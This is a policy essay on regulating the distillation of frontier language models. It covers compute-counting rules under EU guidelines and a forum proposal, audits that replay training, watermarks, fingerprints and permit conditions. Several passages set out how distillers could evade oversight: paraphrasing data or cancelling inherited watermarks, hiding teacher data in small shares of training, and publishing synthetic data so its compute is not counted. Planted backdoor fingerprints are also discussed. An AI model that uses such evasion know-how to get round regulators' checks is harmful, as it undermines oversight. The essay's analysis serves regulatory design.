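| Its training, the writing of the data and the teacher's training | About 1.001 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Fails, at ten times the cap |

Adding the computation that wrote the data makes little difference, because the teacher would have to write about 50 trillion tokens to push the student over the cap. But if the teacher's training is added, the student exceeds the cap even if the teacher wrote only one sentence of its data. So does a tiny model that learned only how to sort email from the teacher. Under this rule, a cap of 10²⁵ is in effect a complete ban on distilling any model whose own training exceeded 10²⁵.

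A regulator might soften the rule by counting only a share of the teacher's training compute toward the student's total. If the teacher generates 10 trillion tokens over its lifetime, the student used a thousandth of them and would take on a thousandth of the teacher's training compute, or 10²³ FLOP. The student would pass, with a total of about 2 × 10²³. But if the developer had trained the teacher privately and used it for nothing else, the student would take on the whole 10²⁶ and fail. The student could be identical in both cases, because the share depends on how much else the teacher was used for rather than on how much the student learned.

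### The European rule on synthetic data

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should calculate whether a model exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If a model is trained on another model's outputs, the compute used to generate those outputs counts toward the threshold, but the compute used to train the other model does not. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. A model above the threshold is legal, though its developer must notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks.

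If a developer trains on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the computation used to generate the data counts, including for samples the developer threw away. A developer who generates 100 answers and keeps the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. If the teacher in the example had written ten tokens for every one the developer kept, generating the data would have taken 2 × 10²² FLOP and the student's total would be 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Some companies object that this computation is a poor guide to what a model learned, because little of what they generate ends up in the final training data. The Commission answers that the developer could not have picked the 10 good answers without generating the other 90.

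The Commission does not count failed data-generation experiments whose results the developer discards. It may be hard to tell a failed experiment from a large batch of rejected samples, and the developer decides which label applies. The guidelines also allow a 30% error in the total. In the original example, the teacher's output adds only 2%, so a developer could omit it by mistake and stay well within that margin.

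The guidelines expressly exclude the compute that trained any parent model used in distillation. The Commission treats a company's own distilled models differently, because it regards everything a developer does after its large initial training run, including distillation, as part of the same model's lifecycle. If the developer of the 10²⁶ teacher distilled it into a smaller version, that version would count as the same model and carry the same obligations.

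This may explain why Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) says that the original model's compute counts towards distilled versions. That is roughly right about what happens to a company's own distilled models, but hard to reconcile with the exclusion of parent models as a description of how compute is added up.

According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission can also designate an outsider's student model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. This test suits distilled models better than a FLOP count because it depends on what the student can do. It works only if the Commission knows that the student exists and has examined it.

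### Counting everything in a model's causal history

A proposal posted on an online forum for AI safety would count far more computation. The total for a planned training run would cover all the computation in its causal history since before September 2021, including that used to train any base model the developer starts from and any model that wrote some of the training data. It would also cover the models whose outputs trained those models, and so on back. Inspectors would have to oversee any run above one threshold, and a run above a higher threshold would need the consent of every government in the scheme and a supermajority of an expert board.

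Under this rule, the student in the example has a total of at least 10²⁶ FLOP, and more if the teacher had teachers. Aguirre's accounting rules give the same total. This would prevent anyone from using a chain of students to hide where a capability came from. The rule should count each computation only once, because otherwise a developer who used two students of the same teacher would have to count the teacher's training twice.

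The difficulty is that people have published language models' answers on many ordinary web pages since 2022, usually without a label. If a university trains a small model with 10²¹ FLOP on recent web pages, and one page contains an answer from the 10²⁶ FLOP teacher, the small model's total becomes 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred thousand times what the university used. Nearly every new language model would exceed the cap, and the count would no longer distinguish dangerous models from harmless ones.

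The forum proposal deals with this through a safe harbour. A developer who starts from random parameters and trains only on text that provably existed before September 2021 need not count anything further. This is easy to check against old archives, but the model would know nothing about later events, laws or medical research. The safe harbour would also exclude newer text written entirely by people, whose authors would have trouble proving that no model had helped them.

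The Commission avoids the problem by exempting publicly accessible synthetic data, on the grounds that it may be "indistinguishable from other publicly accessible data". But a developer could then publish its synthetic data before training on it and leave the computation used to generate it out of the count. Publication would give the data to competitors, which discourages this somewhat. A better exemption would not cover datasets that were identified as a model's answers when they were published.

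### Checking the training data

Every design except a total ban requires somebody to find out what a student model learned from. The most direct method is to require developers to keep a record for each dataset. The record could include the dataset's source, the models that wrote or rewrote it, the number of tokens they generated and the number the developer kept. It could also include a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, so that an inspector could tell if anyone replaced them later.

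European law already requires some of this. Developers must keep technical documentation that covers training data and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. They must also publish a summary of the content they trained on. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses systemic risk. An open-source student model below the systemic-risk threshold would therefore come with a public summary but perhaps no detailed records.

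An inspector can check records against other evidence. Outputs bought from a commercial provider leave invoices, and a teacher running on rented chips leaves usage logs. The student's size and training compute also show roughly how much text it processed. If the student in the example has 8 billion parameters, 10²³ FLOP is enough for about 2 trillion tokens, at six operations per parameter per token. The teacher's 10 billion tokens would be 0.5% of that, so leaving them out of the records would not create a noticeable gap.

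A more demanding audit would repeat parts of the training. Developers save copies of a model as training proceeds, so an inspector could take one of these copies, train it for a short stretch on the data in the records, and see whether the result matches the next saved copy. Suppose the run has 10,000 stretches and the hidden data appear in 50 of them. If the inspector repeats 100 stretches chosen at random, the chance of hitting at least one of the 50 is

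1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%.

The inspector would have to repeat about 600 stretches, or 6% of the training, to have a 95% chance of detecting banned distillation. Developers usually distil towards the end of training, so checking the last stages more heavily would reduce the amount of training the inspector has to repeat. The calculation assumes that the inspector can tell a real mismatch from small numerical differences between chips.

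Audits work on developers who are covered by the rules and required to show their records. For all other developers, an inspector has to examine the model itself for signs that it was trained on another model's outputs.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a model leaves in its writing. A common method uses a secret key and the preceding words to split the vocabulary into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours tokens from one half. Readers don't notice the pattern, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens, which should make up about 50% of a text without the watermark.

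A student trained on watermarked text may pick up a faint version of the same preference. If it picks favoured tokens g times in n, the strength of the evidence in standard deviations is

z = (g − n/2) ÷ √(n/4).

Suppose the student picks favoured tokens 51% of the time. Then g − n/2 is 0.01n and z is 0.02√n, which reaches 5 at 62,500 tokens. If the tokens are independent, a model with no preference would reach that score by chance about once in 3.5 million tests. A tester can generate 62,500 tokens in minutes, so even a very weak trace can be conclusive if the distiller has done nothing to remove it.

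Experiments support the basic idea. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on text that included a watermarked model's answers. With access to the student's parameters, they could detect the watermark even when it was present in only 5% of the training text. The chance of so strong a signal in a model not trained on watermarked text was less than one in 100,000. In our example, the teacher's answers make up only 0.5% of the student's training text, though their share would be higher within a short final stage of training if the developer concentrated them there.

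But distillers can remove the watermark that a student model inherits. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried paraphrasing the training data before distillation and cancelling the watermark while the student runs. Targeted paraphrasing and cancellation both removed the inherited watermark completely, and cancellation also preserved what the student had learned. Watermarks are therefore useful mainly against distillers who are careless or don't know about them. Detecting a watermark also doesn't prove a breach, because the student could have picked up the pattern from watermarked text on the web.

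A fingerprint identifies a particular model. An owner can plant one by training the teacher to give an odd reply to a secret phrase, and can then try the phrase on suspected students. The backdoor experiments in *Inherited or Learned?* suggest that planted behaviour can pass to students through text alone. A distiller who filters out strange answers might remove the fingerprint by accident.

Other methods compare the ordinary outputs of two models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) used this approach, without access to the parameters, to look for derived models among more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters. Between 90 and 95% of the models they identified as derived really were, and they found 80 to 90% of all the derived ones. Most of these had been fine-tuned from another model's parameters. A student model that is trained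 on a teacher's text but starts from a different base model will probably resemble the teacher less.

The usefulness of such tests also depends on how common distillation is among the models tested. Suppose an inspector screens 1,000 models, of which 20 are students of a protected teacher, with a test that finds 85% of students and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The test will flag 17 students and about 20 models that are not. A flag is then a good reason to ask for training records but a poor reason to impose a penalty. So is a model's naming a protected teacher as its maker, because many web pages contain such answers.

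Providers can also alter outputs so that models trained on them learn less. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) presents a way of choosing tokens that made a model's reasoning traces much less useful as training data but left its performance practically unchanged. Hiding the traces has a similar purpose. An inspector can't use either measure to identify who has broken the rules, but a permit could require them as precautions. They make the service worse for honest customers who read the traces to check an answer, and they don't stop a permit holder from distilling its own model using unaltered outputs.

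### Objections to a legal ban

Academic researchers often train on the outputs of stronger models because they can't afford to train a strong model, and a ban could end work such as the s1 experiment. New York's law exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. Exempting institutions is simple, but universities also publish the models they train, and once a student model's parameters are public, it makes little difference who trained it. A regulator could let researchers distil freely inside their own institutions and require tests only before they publish a student model trained on a protected teacher's outputs. Many student models are plainly harmless and would need a quick review, or researchers would stop publishing.

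Small developers would have to keep records and perhaps pay for tests, while the largest companies could absorb the cost. New York's $5 million floor was one answer, but regulators care about distillation because it is cheap, so a floor based on cost exempts the cases that matter most to them. It would be better for the ban to cover only the outputs of the most capable models, perhaps a dozen. A small company could then train on anything else, including the outputs of many open-weight models, without keeping special records, though it would lose access to the best training data.

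Open weights are a harder problem, because a distiller can run a published teacher privately. H.R. 8283 protects only closed models. The European counting rule covers a developer who uses a published teacher, because private synthetic data counts whichever model generated it, but this works only if the developer reports the data honestly. There is no good solution for models already in circulation. For new ones, a regulator deciding whether to permit publication should assume that people will distil the model, and assess both the model and what its students could do.

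The ban would not bind countries outside the regime. If American developers could not distil and Chinese developers could, it might slow only the companies that follow the rules. However, a permit binds the owner of the teacher model, whom the regulator can reach wherever the customer is. The owner can verify identities, limit bulk purchases and close suspicious accounts, although the disputes of 2026 suggest that determined distillers get through. Sanctions add some pressure. An agreement among governments, such as the MIRI draft, would do more, but only if the signatories counted distilled student models in the same way. None of these measures stops a foreign developer from distilling a capable model of its own. In that case a ban on outputs provides a delay, and regulators should value it as one.

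### What a workable condition would define

A permit condition could combine the strongest parts of these laws. It could adopt H.R. 8283's emphasis on fraud and circumvention, the 2025 RAISE Act's idea that a distilled model is itself regulated, and the European guidelines' rule that a company's own distilled version counts as the same model. Counting the teacher's FLOP would help little. If the count includes only the FLOP used to generate the data, it changes almost nothing. Including the teacher's training amounts to a ban on all its students, which a regulator could more simply write into the condition directly.

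| Term to define | A possible definition |
|---|---|
| Protected teachers | Models that the regulator names in a public list and reviews every year |
| Training on outputs | Training a model to reproduce a protected teacher's text, probabilities or judgments, directly or through another student |
| Knowledge | The developer knew, or could have learned from a dataset's description, that a protected teacher wrote the data |
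| People bound | The permit holder and its affiliates directly, and customers through terms that the holder must impose and enforce |
| Exempt students | Classifiers kept private, and research models that stay inside the institution |
| Status of other students | The same conditions as the teacher until the regulator has tested the student |
| Reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts | Allowed, with new tests when the model improves by a set amount |
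| Records | The source of each dataset, the models that wrote it, and the tokens generated and kept |
| Evidence of breach | Records, account data or an audit; a watermark or fingerprint alone only justifies an investigation |

The rule's burden depends most on which teacher models it protects, because every other term applies only to student models trained on their outputs. Requiring that developers know they are training on a protected model's outputs keeps ordinary web text out of the rule, but it also exempts some developers who did not look closely at their data.

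The rule on a student model's status replaces a flat ban with a presumption. A permit holder could still distil its model into a cheaper one for customers, but it would have to keep the teacher's inference caps and tool restrictions on the student until tests showed they were unnecessary. If the regulator set the teacher's cap in tokens, it should lower the cap for a student that achieves the same results with fewer tokens.

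The condition also has to say what happens to a student model trained in breach of it. A fine alone lets the developer keep the model and treat the fine as the price of the data. The regulator could order a developer within its jurisdiction to withdraw the student until it had been tested, and to delete it if it failed. That order would be ineffective if the developer had already published the parameters or was beyond the regulator's reach. The regulator could then penalize only a permit holder that had failed to take the required precautions.
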